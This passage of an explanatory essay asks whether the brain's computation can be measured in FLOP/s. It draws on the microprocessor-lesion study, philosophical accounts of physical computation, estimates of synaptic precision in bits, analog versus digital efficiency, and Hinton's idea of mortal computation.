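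A V100's designers can say which of its steps are the arithmetic, so nobody makes this mistake with it. For the brain, neuroscientists would have to find this out by experiment. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether their field's standard methods can do this for the 6502, where the answer is known. They had the chip's complete wiring diagram and recorded the state of every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

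Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, imitating neuroscientists' studies of damage to parts of the brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest were needed for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, but they belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders. A careless researcher might have concluded that they were specific to that game. Jonas and Kording also treated each switch from off to on as a spike and looked for transistors that responded to what was on the screen. A few closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but we know from the chip's design that they have no direct role in setting it.

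Other methods gave partly correct results. An algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections identified several types, although the chip has only one physical type. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, small stores for the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results collect, but it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

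None of this revealed that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to its arithmetic unit, which an engineering student learns. Without knowing what an instruction or an addition is, the researchers could not have counted how many the chip performs per second.

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too far from processors to brains. They studied only the first moments of three games, and some of their methods can detect only simple, linear relationships. But in most respects the chip should have been the easier case, since it is small and has no randomness, and they could record and alter every part of it. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary on the experiment, also points out that we don't know whether the brain can be described as a hierarchy of modules, as a processor can. If it can't, the brain may have no counterpart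 to an instruction, and better methods would not find one.

### What a simulation costs and what the system computes

The amount of computation needed to simulate a system depends on how much physical detail the simulation includes, and most of that detail may have nothing to do with any computation the system performs. As an extreme case, researchers can simulate a single ion channel atom by atom. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, such simulations typically cover less than a millionth of a second, and at most a few microseconds on the most powerful machines. Channels often take milliseconds or longer to open or close. Yet the channel works roughly like a switch for the neuron. An ordinary computer can simulate every transistor in a 6502 processor, if slowly, and the 6502 can run any program that fits in its memory. Simulating a few molecules can therefore take more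 computation than simulating a whole processor that computes far more than they do.

The problem is even clearer in the last row of the emulation table, where the figure of 1e43 FLOP/s comes from tracking 1e25 molecules at very short intervals. Water with the mass of a brain, 1.4 kilograms, contains about 5e25 molecules, so simulating it on the same assumptions would take 5e43 FLOP/s. That is five times the figure for the brain, but nobody thinks the water does more computing.

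A simpler model of a neuron can sometimes reproduce its behaviour with far less arithmetic. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich compared models of single neurons by how many features of real neurons' firing they could reproduce. In his comparison, which the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap reprints, the Hodgkin-Huxley model reproduces 19 features at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, while Izhikevich's own model reproduces 21 at 13 FLOP per millisecond, roughly a ninetieth of the arithmetic. However, the saving depends on the accuracy required. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites later work in which his model needed hundreds or thousands of FLOP per millisecond for higher accuracy.

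A simulation may also use a huge amount of computation and do none of the brain's useful work. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 project at Fudan University that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120 of the brain's speed. The team had to guess how individual neurons connect from a brain scan a million times coarser than a cell, and they included only about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The project shows that a machine can run a network of this size, but there is no reason to expect the network to read or plan.

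### When does a physical system compute at all?

If the computation needed to simulate a brain doesn't measure how much the brain itself computes, some other fact might. Philosophers disagree about whether such facts exist. Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988) gives the most radical argument that they don't. Suppose a program switches between two states, A and B, in the order A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms keep moving, so it is in a different physical condition in each of four seconds. We can call its conditions in the first and third seconds "A" and those in the second and fourth "B". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B and has therefore run the program, and a longer program only requires more labels.

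John Searle argued in the early 1990s that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the same structure as the program. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation could exclude the wall, but he still thought that nothing computes as a matter of physics alone, since an observer has to interpret physical states as symbols. Counting the brain's operations is hopeless on Putnam's view, because a rock performs as many as we like, and on Searle's view the count is a fact about our interpretation. Neither view affects how many FLOP/s a computer needs to do a person's job, because finding that out requires counting only the computer's operations.

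David Chalmers replied in two papers in the 1990s that Putnam's labels only describe what the rock happened to do. A program also specifies what would have happened from another state or with another input, and labels chosen afterwards don't guarantee that the rock would have behaved that way. Chalmers found that requiring this was not enough, because a rock with little more than a clock and a dial could still satisfy it for simple programs that take no input. He therefore also required the parts of the program's state, such as the separate bits in memory, to correspond to separate physical parts that affect one another as the program specifies. A computer running WordStar meets this requirement, but a wall would meet it only by an incredible coincidence.

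If Chalmers is right, whether a brain runs a given program is an objective fact, and we could in principle count the program's steps. But he accepts that a complex system can run many programs at once, so we still have to choose which program's steps to count, just as we have to choose between counting the 6502's gate operations and counting its instructions.

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, set out most fully in *Physical Computation* (2015), is more selective. In his view, a system computes only if it is a mechanism with the function of computing, which means processing things such as voltage levels or spikes according to a rule that depends on the differences between them rather than on what they are made of. A rock doesn't compute because it has no function, and a stomach doesn't because its function, digestion, depends on the specific chemistry of food and acid.

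Piccinini's account gives us a reason to leave out most of what the larger brain counts include. Many of a neuron's proteins keep the cell alive or hold it together, and their movements would not count as operations. Spikes probably would, since their function is to carry signals. But an adder is made of gates, and both have the function of processing bits. Some ion channels may have a computational function too. The account therefore leaves several kinds of things we could count, and it doesn't give a way to convert each into FLOP.

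### The case for counting synaptic events

Synaptic events are still the easiest unit to defend, because each one applies a synaptic weight, the connection strength that learning changes. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap suggests that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused patient who cannot form new memories. Synapses are also so numerous that they account for most of the computation in most detailed models, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom propose synaptic updates per second as a useful measure, together with the computation each update needs.

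Models with little more than simple neurons and synaptic strengths can also reproduce some real behaviour. Schons describes one that a group at UC Berkeley published in 2024, based on the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When the researchers simulated the taste of sugar, the model's activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. It also reproduced the brain activity behind feeding and grooming. The model included no proteins or individual ion channels, but most of the simulated brain was silent during these tests, and it did not learn or fly.

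The main objection is that a synapse may do more than apply one stored strength. Sandberg and Bostrom think models with a single number per synapse are very likely too simple, though they expect a handful of numbers to cover most of what researchers have observed. About 200 kinds of molecule take part in changing a synapse's strength, but many may be redundant. A neuron's branches can also combine signals before they reach the cell body, which a count of synaptic events leaves out.

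Counting synaptic events therefore assumes that a program can ignore everything else that happens in a neuron, or approximate it with little computation. Experiments can test this assumption. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies, then determining which details a model needs to behave like the animal. If a simulated fly could learn as well as a real one using only spikes and a few numbers per synapse, that would be much better evidence for using synaptic events as the unit than a more accurate count of synapses.

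## How does an analog, noisy signal convert into digital operations?

A FLOP works on numbers with a fixed number of bits. But when a spike reaches a synapse, the receiving neuron's voltage shifts by an amount that can vary smoothly, and the same synapse can produce a different shift each time. To replace a synaptic event with arithmetic, a programmer has to decide how many bits to use to represent the shift. Noise in the brain limits how many bits can matter. If the shift were perfectly smooth and reliable, no finite number of bits would be enough to represent it exactly.

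### What "analog" means

People usually call a signal analog if it can take any value within a range, and digital if it can take only certain separate values. A mercury thermometer is analog, and a light switch is digital. Maley (2022), in *How (and why) to think that the brain is literally a computer*, prefers a definition based on how a system represents things. In his view, an analog computer represents a quantity by another quantity that rises and falls with it, while a digital computer represents a number by its digits.

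His example is the number 86. An analog electronic computer can represent it as 86 volts in a single circuit element. A digital computer writes it in binary as 01010110 and uses eight elements, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. To get from 86 to 87, the analog machine raises its voltage by one volt and the digital machine changes its last digit. Under this definition, an analog signal can move in steps, just as a clock hand that jumps once a second still shows the time by its angle.

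The two definitions can classify spikes differently. Spiking looks digital because a neuron either fires or doesn't, but it can be analog in Maley's sense, where one magnitude represents another. He describes a moth whose hearing neurons fire more often as a bat's calls get louder, so the firing rate represents loudness. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it takes erratic evasive action. Maley thinks the brain is probably an analog computer, though he allows that its representations could be of some other kind.

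Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that neural computation is neither digital nor analog but a kind of its own. Spikes are separate events, so a series of them isn't a continuous signal. But they aren't digits either, because their effect on the receiving neuron usually depends on their rate and timing, which vary by degree.

Other parts of the brain also mix analog and digital features. Voltages inside a neuron vary continuously, and spikes can occur at any moment, since the brain has no central clock. Synapses release chemicals partly by chance, and many spikes trigger no release. The rule that spikes are all-or-nothing also has exceptions. Carlsmith cites evidence that a spike's height and duration can affect how much chemical a synapse releases, and that some neurons in the early sensory systems release it continuously, without spiking. He found it unclear how much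 these effects matter in a living brain.

The conversion into FLOP depends on how many different values of a signal the rest of the brain can tell apart, not on which label is right.

### Effective precision

A noiseless voltage could hold an unlimited amount of information, because each further decimal place could carry another digit. In a real neuron the voltage jitters, and the jitter drowns out all but the first digit or two. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out in the 1940s how much information survives. For one measurement of a noisy signal, the effective precision is

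bits = ½ × log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The signal-to-noise ratio here is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is the typical distance of values from their average.

Suppose a voltage typically varies by 5 millivolts as its inputs change, and noise typically adds or subtracts 0.5 millivolts. The signal is 10 times as large as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares their power, is 100. The effective precision is ½ × log₂(101), or 3.3 bits, which is enough for about 10 distinct levels. If a program stored this voltage with 64 bits, most of them would record noise. The noise would have to fall to about 0.02 millivolts for the voltage to carry 8 bits.

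The formula assumes that both the signal and the noise follow a bell curve and that the noise is equally large at every signal level. It applies to a single measurement. Averaging four independent measurements halves the noise, which adds about one bit, and averaging 100 adds about 3.3 bits. A signal that changes slowly, or that many neurons share, can therefore be much more precise than any single measurement of it.

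### How many bits a synapse stores

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues estimated how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. They used electron microscope images to reconstruct a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories. The block was six thousandths of a millimetre across, and they searched it for places where one neuron's output fibre had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have received the same spikes and been exposed to the same activity in the receiving branch, so learning should have made them equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

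Bartol and colleagues used the size of a synapse as a stand-in for its strength, since the two are closely correlated. In 17 pairs, seven of them from two other rats, the two synapses were nearly the same size, with a typical standard deviation of 8.3 percent of the pair's average. The largest synapse overall was about 60 times the size of the smallest.

The estimate of how many sizes fit into that range assumes that an ideal observer must tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With an 8.3 percent standard deviation, neighbouring sizes must differ by about 17 percent. Multiplying by 1.17 about 26 times covers a 60-fold range, so there are 26 distinguishable sizes, which is log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits.

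This threshold is lenient because the observer still confuses neighbouring sizes 31 percent of the time. If the sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, Shannon's formula gives slightly less than 4 bits for the same measurements.

In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024), Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed synapses from the original block with a method that needs no such threshold. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of about 5. This gives 4.1 bits at the frequencies observed, or 4.59 if every size were equally common. They also report that the 2015 method tends to overestimate and is sensitive to outliers. Including the full range of sizes, with one very large synapse from an earlier study, raises the 2015 method's count from 26 to 39, but the new method's count only from 24 to 25.

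So 4 to 5 bits is a reasonable estimate for these synapses, but it rests on very few pairs from one region of the rat brain. Samavat and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound because synapses could store more information in chemical changes that their size doesn't reflect.

A synapse also stores its strength far more precisely than it can transmit it with one spike. Suppose a spike has a 20 percent chance of releasing any chemical. The standard deviation of its effect is then twice the average. If we take the squared average as the signal and the variance as the noise, Shannon's formula gives only 0.16 bits. This estimate is very rough because the formula assumes the noise follows a bell curve, while here the effect either happens or doesn't.

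Bartol and colleagues calculate that it would take 581 such spikes to average this randomness down to 8.3 percent. That takes almost ten minutes at one spike per second, and more than an hour and a half at 0.1 per second, the low end of Carlsmith's range. Bartol and colleagues suggest that slow chemical reactions inside the synapse average over the spikes when setting the synapse's size. A neuron that has to react within a fraction of a second can't average over that many spikes from one synapse, but it can combine the effects of many synapses at once. A program may therefore need about 5 bits to store a synaptic weight, and fewer to represent the effect of one spike.

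### What each extra bit costs

Some kinds of hardware need far more resources than others to reach the same precision. In *Analog Versus Digital*, Sarpeshkar (1998) counted 4 to 8 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one, a comparison that Carlsmith quotes.

Analog circuits need few parts because they use physical laws to do much of their arithmetic. Two currents that flow into the same wire add up without extra circuitry. Under some conditions, the current through a transistor depends exponentially on a voltage, so a circuit can multiply two numbers by adding their logarithms. A digital circuit must build the same operations from gates that each handle a few bits.

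Counting parts can therefore understate what a system does as well as overstate it. Someone who counts an analog part as one digital switch could miss arithmetic that would take hundreds of switches.

Analog's advantage shrinks as precision rises. By Shannon's formula, each extra bit requires about four times the signal-to-noise ratio, and an analog circuit usually needs proportionally more energy, material or averaging time to achieve it. In high-precision circuits that convert analog signals to digital ones, for example, one more bit can increase power use up to fourfold, according to the computing magazine ACM Queue. A digital circuit only needs more gates. If the resources an analog circuit needs quadruple with each bit, going from 8 to 16 bits multiplies them by 65,536. The resources needed for a digital multiplication grow roughly with the square of the number of bits, so they only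 quadruple, and above some level of precision the digital circuit needs less than the analog one.

In *Analog synthetic biology*, Sarpeshkar (2014) calculated where this crossover lies for addition inside a yeast cell. The analog method needs only two genes that produce the same protein, whose total amount is the sum. A digital method needs 17n − 7 different protein signals for n-bit numbers, or 163 for 10 bits. The analog method uses less energy up to nearly 10 bits, where either method would use almost all the cell's energy. With assumptions more favourable to the digital method, the crossover falls to about 7 bits. The crossover differs for other tasks and for electronics or neurons, but a synapse with 4 or 5 bits is in the range where analog methods tend to do well.

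Physics also sets a minimum energy for digital arithmetic, which depends on precision. Carlsmith cites a 2011 estimate by Hänninen and colleagues that the most efficient existing design for multiplying two n-bit numbers erases 8n² bits. That is 128 erasures at 4 bits and 512 at 8 bits. By Landauer's principle, the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most 7e21 erasures per second. A digital machine with the same power and temperature could therefore perform at most about 5e19 multiplications per second at 4 bits, or 1e19 at 8 bits. The 8-bit figure is the low end of Carlsmith's range for the upper limit based on the brain's energy use. A better design might erase only the 8 bits that any ordinary 8-bit operation loses, which would raise the limit to 9e20.

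Sarpeshkar concludes that the most efficient computers would combine analog and digital computation. Analog signals pick up noise at every stage, and the noise builds up over a long calculation. Digital circuits remove it at each stage, since a voltage of 4.8 still counts as a 5 and the next gate sends out a clean 5. He therefore proposes spreading a calculation over many analog units of moderate precision and using digital signals to clean up the results and pass them on. An experimental chip adds 16-bit numbers this way, using four analog units, each precise to only 4 bits.

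The brain looks a lot like such a mixture. A neuron adds up its inputs as continuous voltages, then sends out spikes, which travel down a long fibre more reliably than a small voltage would. *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* explores the hypothesis that a neuron's spiking mechanism converts an analog current into a digital signal. Engineers often make such converters more accurate by sampling a signal much faster than it changes. Consistent with this, the timing of spikes is about ten times finer than the fastest changes that get through the neuron's branches. Sarpeshkar thinks the brain probably computes in a mixed way, but he argues from what would be efficient, so his argument depends on evolution having made the brain efficient.

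### Exactness, chaos and useful noise

A digital computer can never copy a continuous system exactly, and Maley thinks the need to approximate shows that digital and analog computation work in fundamentally different ways. But a machine can perform the brain's tasks without working in the same way, and the brain can't reproduce its own voltages exactly either. If a program's rounding adds an independent error of 0.1 millivolts to the voltage with 0.5 millivolts of noise, the total error rises to only 0.51 millivolts, because the squares of independent errors add. If a 2 percent increase in noise ruined a person's performance, ordinary variations in the brain would already ruin it.

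Rounding is this harmless only if the errors are independent. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 inputs, each with an error of one unit. Independent errors mostly cancel and typically leave a total of about 32 units. But if a program rounds every input down, the errors can add up to 1,000 units. So a program needs both enough bits and a way of rounding that doesn't push the results in one direction.

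Time must also be divided into steps. Carlsmith notes that neurons in the owl's hearing system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. A simulation that advances one millisecond at a time would need 100 times as many updates to match this. If every synapse in the human brain needed such fine steps, the total would rise from 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second to 1e19 to 1e20. Carlsmith thinks such cases may be too rare to change the total much. A program can also store each spike's arrival time as a number. Dividing a second into ten-microsecond intervals gives 100,000 possible times, which fit into 17 bits. For simple neuron models, the program can then work out what happened between two spikes in a single calculation.

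A more interesting objection is that parts of the brain may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so a rounding error soon makes a simulation drift away from the original. More precision hardly helps. If the error doubles every ten milliseconds, eight more bits keep the simulation accurate for only another 80 milliseconds. If parts of the brain are chaotic, no practical computer could track exactly what they do for long.

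A brain that is both chaotic and noisy can't repeat its own activity exactly. If it started twice from almost the same state, its spikes would soon differ, but the person could still add two numbers or recognise a friend both times. A machine that performs the task therefore only has to do one of the many things the brain might have done. Similarly, climate models can estimate how rainy future winters will be without predicting the weather on any given day.

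This reply doesn't help someone who wants to predict what a particular person will do next, because a small difference might change a close decision. It also doesn't apply when a simulation gets the overall pattern wrong. If rounding made neurons slightly too excitable, for example, the simulated brain might drift into something like a seizure. A programmer would have to fix that failure whether or not the brain is chaotic.

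Noise might also be useful, in which case a program that leaves it out would lose something. Bartol and colleagues point out that some algorithms estimate an uncertain quantity by drawing many random samples and seeing which values come up most often, and that unreliable synapses could provide those samples. Randomness also helps to train artificial networks. A method called dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on chance patterns in its training data. Sarpeshkar adds that noise can help a system search through a huge number of combinations, or detect a signal that would otherwise be too weak to cross a threshold.

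This is a reason to include noise in a program, but digital computers do that routinely. Dropout, for example, runs on ordinary chips. A simple generator of pseudo-random numbers, which are predictable in principle but random enough for most purposes, needs about six operations per number. Even generating one number for every synaptic event would fit within the upper part of Carlsmith's allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP. Strictly, these operations shift and compare bits, so they are not FLOP, and a FLOP/s figure would leave them out.

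### One synaptic event at 64, 8 or 4 bits

Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Carlsmith that his best guess for a synaptic event was 10 to 100 FLOP rather than a single addition, since a synapse might adjust its effect to recent spikes and nearby chemicals, and could have dozens of internal states (Open Philanthropy, *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*). He thought thousands of FLOP would be very strange, partly because each mechanism inside a synapse is somewhat random. If so, noise limits the number of operations as well as their precision.

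None of these counts specifies how many bits each operation uses. The table shows how much this precision matters. Its last column gives the number of Nvidia B200 chips needed to reach 1e15 FLOP/s at their peak rate.

| Bits per number | Possible values | Bit erasures per multiplication (8n²) | B200 chips for 1e15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 128 | 1/18 |
| 8 | 256 | 512 | 1/9 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 2/9 |
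| 64 | 1.8e19 | 32,768 | 25 |

(The erasure formula is for whole numbers. Floating-point multiplication erases somewhat fewer bits, because the exponents only need adding.)

If someone says that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s matches the brain but doesn't give the numerical precision, that machine could be an eighteenth of a chip or 25 chips.

Storing a synaptic weight takes far fewer than 64 bits. Four bits are slightly too few to distinguish 24 or 26 sizes, and eight are more than enough. The neuron's voltage needs more bits than each weight because it sums many inputs. Adding 10,000 four-bit numbers without rounding can take 18 bits. AI chips handle this by multiplying low-precision numbers and keeping the running total at a higher precision.

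Programmers can greatly reduce the precision of current AI systems. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, store most of their weights, the adjustable numbers that correspond loosely to synaptic weights, at 4.25 bits each. Each weight has 4 bits of its own, and each group of 32 weights shares another 8 bits that set the group's scale. The 4.25-bit figure is close to the estimate for a rat's synapse, though this may well be a coincidence.

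Training is harder, because it consists of many tiny changes to the weights. If each change is a tenth of the gap between two storable values, ordinary rounding cancels every one of them and the network never learns. Stochastic rounding solves this by moving the weight a full step with a probability of one tenth, so that the changes are right on average. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) used this method, among others, to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, with most of the arithmetic done at 4 bits. The model performed about as well as one trained at 8 bits. Some parts of the network were kept at higher precision, so no single number of bits describes the training.

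A detailed simulation of neurons can't save nearly as much by using fewer bits. It advances in very short steps, and the voltage changes so little in each step that a 4-bit number would usually stay the same, so programmers normally use 32 or 64 bits. This widens the gap between the 1e19 FLOP/s in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and Carlsmith's 1e15. If the simulation needs 64 bits and a program that only performs the brain's tasks can manage with 4, the simulation would take 250,000 B200 chips and the program an eighteenth of one. The simulation would then need 4.5 million times as much hardware, rather than 10,000 times as much.

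## Does the brain have hardware and software?

A B200 chip can run a neuron simulation and then a weather forecast. Its circuits stay the same and only the program changes, so one FLOP/s rating describes the chip whatever program it runs. In a brain, by contrast, much of what a person learns becomes part of the machinery that does the thinking. This difference affects what a FLOP/s figure for a brain can mean, even if the figure correctly estimates how much computing power would replace one.

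### The line between machine and program

Most computers follow a design that John von Neumann described in 1945, in which one memory holds both the program's instructions and its data. To make the computer do something else, you only have to change the instructions. The MOS 6502 processor, for example, can run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall on the same 3,510 transistors.

Kleiner (2024) explains in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that the boundary between hardware and software is the chip's instruction set. The instruction set is the list of operations the chip can carry out, and every program is a combination of these operations. Two chips with the same instruction set can differ in size and speed and still run the same program. Programmers therefore don't need to know how a chip adds, and a copy of a program works as well as the original.

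When an artificial neural network runs on a chip, what it has learned is also data. Its weights are numbers in memory, and the circuits that multiply by them never change. Deleting the weights erases everything the network has learned without damaging the chip.

A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of its synapses and the layout of its connections. In the LessWrong discussion *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Jake Cannell argues that when a spike arrives, a synapse does the equivalent of reading a weight, multiplying and adding at low precision, and writing an updated weight. An ordinary chip stores its weights in one place and multiplies in another, but a synapse does both in the same place, so nobody can separate the weights from the hardware that computes with them.

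In a looser sense, people do run software. Someone who has learned long division can apply it to any two numbers, and a cook can follow a recipe they have never seen. Cannell draws the line between what the genes provide, such as the brain's overall layout and its rules for learning, and the knowledge and skills a person acquires. That division is reasonable, but we can't load the acquired part in a second, copy it to another brain or wipe it to make room for something else, as we can with software.

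### What a FLOP/s rating promises

Nvidia's rating of about 1e14 FLOP/s for the V100 applies to any suitable program. The chip can multiply any pairs of numbers in the right format at up to that rate, whether they describe pixels or share prices, provided the numbers arrive fast enough.

The LessWrong discussion began as a contest with a prize for checking Cannell's claim that the brain is close to the physical limits of efficiency. A commenter called Max objected that Cannell had confused the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation that the synapse performs. He argued that FLOP/s, unlike synaptic events per second, describe what a whole system can do for its user. Nobody can give a brain 1e15 pairs of numbers and get their products back a second later. Max applied this measure to a person in a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announced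 the winners. He estimated that a person would probably need several minutes to multiply two floating-point numbers, which is less than 0.008 FLOP/s.

Cannell replied that the same argument would apply to a student's first neural network on an AI chip. Much of the network's arithmetic may be useless, and some of it will be multiplication by zero, but everyone still counts the FLOP in the usual way, because how many operations a system performs is separate from how well it uses them. A circuit also doesn't have to be programmable for its work to count. Ordinary processors, application-specific chips and field-programmable gate arrays all multiply pairs of numbers. The programmer chooses the pairs on an ordinary processor, the designer fixes them permanently on an application-specific chip, and on a gate array they stay fixed until someone reconfigures the connections. Cannell thinks the brain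 combines the flexibility of a gate array with the efficiency of an application-specific chip, because synapses grow and shrink and new ones form.

Max was not persuaded. A programmer has far less control over the inputs and structure of a brain's computation than over those of a chip's. He also pointed out that simulating a process can take many FLOP even if the process doesn't perform that computation itself.

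I​t seems that each of them is right about a different quantity. Cannell is right that a fixed circuit does work that we can count, as long as we know which of its parts do the arithmetic. Max is right that such a count is not a rating, since it covers only the one thing the circuit does. And Cannell's count, even if correct, doesn't show that human thought needs all those synaptic events, which he accepts is a question about the brain's software and circuits. (The contest's organiser ended up much more sceptical of Cannell's efficiency claims, mainly because of objections to their physics.)

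### A single-purpose chip and a wind tunnel

Suppose engineers build a chip that can run only one language model, with the model's 5 billion weights built permanently into its circuits. It produces 10,000 tokens per second, and each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. The chip therefore performs 5e9 × 2 × 10,000 = 1e14 FLOP/s, the same as a V100. But unlike a V100, it can't run a weather forecasting program.

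We could credit this chip with 1e14 FLOP/s or with zero, depending on what we want to know. A V100 would need 1e14 FLOP/s to run the same model in the same way, so that is the right number for someone who wants to replace the chip. The right number is zero for someone who wants to buy computing power for other work. The 1e14 figure also depends on the chip's design. If half of the weights are zero, the designers can leave out the multipliers for those weights, and the chip will do the same job with 5e13 FLOP/s.

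Machines that mine bitcoin are a real example. A current one makes around 2e14 guesses per second at the solution to a numerical puzzle, and each guess takes several thousand simple operations on whole numbers. A general-purpose computer would need about 1e18 such operations per second to match it. The mining machine can't do anything else, and its FLOP/s rating is zero because it has no floating-point circuits.

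A wind tunnel is harder to rate. An engineer puts a model wing in a stream of air and measures the lift, which a computer can also find by simulating the air. Suppose the simulation divides the air into 1e10 cells and spends 1,000 FLOP on each cell at each of 100,000 steps per second of airflow. Keeping pace with the tunnel takes 1e18 FLOP/s, almost half of what LineShine achieved on the benchmark for the TOP500 list. Making the cells ten times as wide reduces their number by a factor of a thousand and allows steps ten times as long, so the simulation takes only 1e14 FLOP/s. If it still gives the lift accurately enough, 1e14 FLOP/s is enough to replace the tunnel for this purpose, although the air in the tunnel behaves as it did before.

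The single-purpose chip contains multipliers, so it performs a definite number of multiplications. A wind tunnel has no part whose job is to multiply, so the only FLOP/s figure that makes sense for it is the amount a computer would need to give the same answers. That amount depends on which answers we want and how accurate they must be.

| Device | FLOP/s its own parts perform | FLOP/s available for any program | FLOP/s a computer needs to replace it |
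|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e14 | 1e14 | At most 1e14 |
| Single-purpose chip | 1e14 | 0 | At most 1e14 |
| Wind tunnel | None | 0 | 1e14 or 1e18 in the example, depending on the detail |
| Brain | Depends on what counts as an operation | Less than 0.01, by mental arithmetic | 1e13 to 1e17, by Carlsmith's mechanistic method |

The brain is somewhere between the single-purpose chip and the wind tunnel. If a synapse mainly applies a weight, it resembles one of the chip's multipliers, and counting synaptic events is a fair measure of the work done. But if much of the brain's useful work comes from the chemistry and electrical fields around the synapses, the brain is more like the wind tunnel, and the count leaves that work out. In both cases, the last column shows how large a machine would have to be to take over the brain's tasks.

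### Mortal computation

In a 2022 paper, the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton proposed building computers without the separation between hardware and software. He called this "mortal computation" because what such a computer has learned is lost when the hardware dies.

The idea uses cheap, imprecise analog parts. The current through a resistor is the voltage multiplied by the resistor's conductance, so a grid of resistors whose currents flow together can multiply many inputs by many weights and add the results with very little energy. But no two grids are identical. One resistor may conduct 5 percent more than its neighbour, and some connections may be faulty. Digital engineers use energy and careful manufacturing to suppress such differences. Hinton would instead have the computer learn its weights on its own hardware, so that it adapts to the faults and can even exploit them, but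 the weights it learns are useless on any other chip.

This requires a different way of learning. The standard method, backpropagation, works backwards from a network's error to calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected it. That calculation needs an accurate model of what every part does, which nobody has for a chip whose parts vary in unknown ways. In a 2022 paper, Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm as an alternative. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, which doesn't require an exact model of the other layers.

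By 2023, Hinton thought the digital approach was probably much better at acquiring knowledge. In the abstract of a talk at MIT, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he wrote that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. Digital models can also pool what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and average their weight changes, so that every copy benefits from the data the others saw. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

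A new mortal computer has to learn from an old one by example. It is trained until its outputs resemble the old one's, a process Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. Copying a brain through speech would take far too long. If each synapse stores 4.6 bits, as in the rat hippocampus, a brain with 1e14 synapses stores 4.6e14 bits in its synaptic weights, and dictating them at 100 bits per second would take roughly 150,000 years. The listener also couldn't use the weights, because their neurons are connected differently.

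Notes on Hinton's 2025 Toronto talk, *Frontiers of AI*, record the same trade-off. Brains use little energy but share knowledge poorly, so digital computation is preferable if the energy is available. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), an early follow-up to the 2022 paper, puts more emphasis on energy. It accepts that such a program can't be copied naturally to millions of devices, but argues that giving up this ability could save a lot of energy.

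In *Mortal Computation*, Ororbia and Friston (2023) develop the idea into a general theory. They note that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much power as the floating-point operations on those data, so computing inside the memory could save most of that power. They also connect mortal computation to Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their predictions about the world close to what they sense. On this view, intelligence is closely tied to the struggle to stay alive, and a machine with the full range of human behaviour may need a body and some risk of ceasing to exist.

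The energy argument doesn't depend on the rest of the theory, or even on mortality. An engineer can put digital memory next to digital multipliers, which avoids most of the data movement and still allows exact copies. Only the further savings from imprecise analog parts require giving up copying. A chip can also adapt to its own faulty resistors without having any stake in its survival. Ororbia and Friston give theoretical and biological reasons to connect the two, but no example of a task that a machine fails because it isn't mortal.

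How much mortal computation differs from ordinary computation also depends on how we read Hinton. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of operations from a fixed reference list, such as an instruction set, and as mortal if it doesn't. On the weaker of the two readings he describes, a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details are unknown to outsiders, so a digital computer could reproduce it once someone had measured the hardware. Measuring an analog chip might be very laborious, but engineers could probably learn to do it. On the stronger reading, the computation uses physical properties that no standard computation has. Only the stronger reading would give us reason to doubt that some number of FLOP/s is enough, and Hinton's own examples, unknown connections and irregular components, fit the weaker one.

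Kleiner's definition also explains why a brain has no FLOP/s rating. A FLOP is an operation from a reference list, and a chip's rating is the rate at which it can carry out that operation on request, but a brain has no such list to choose from.

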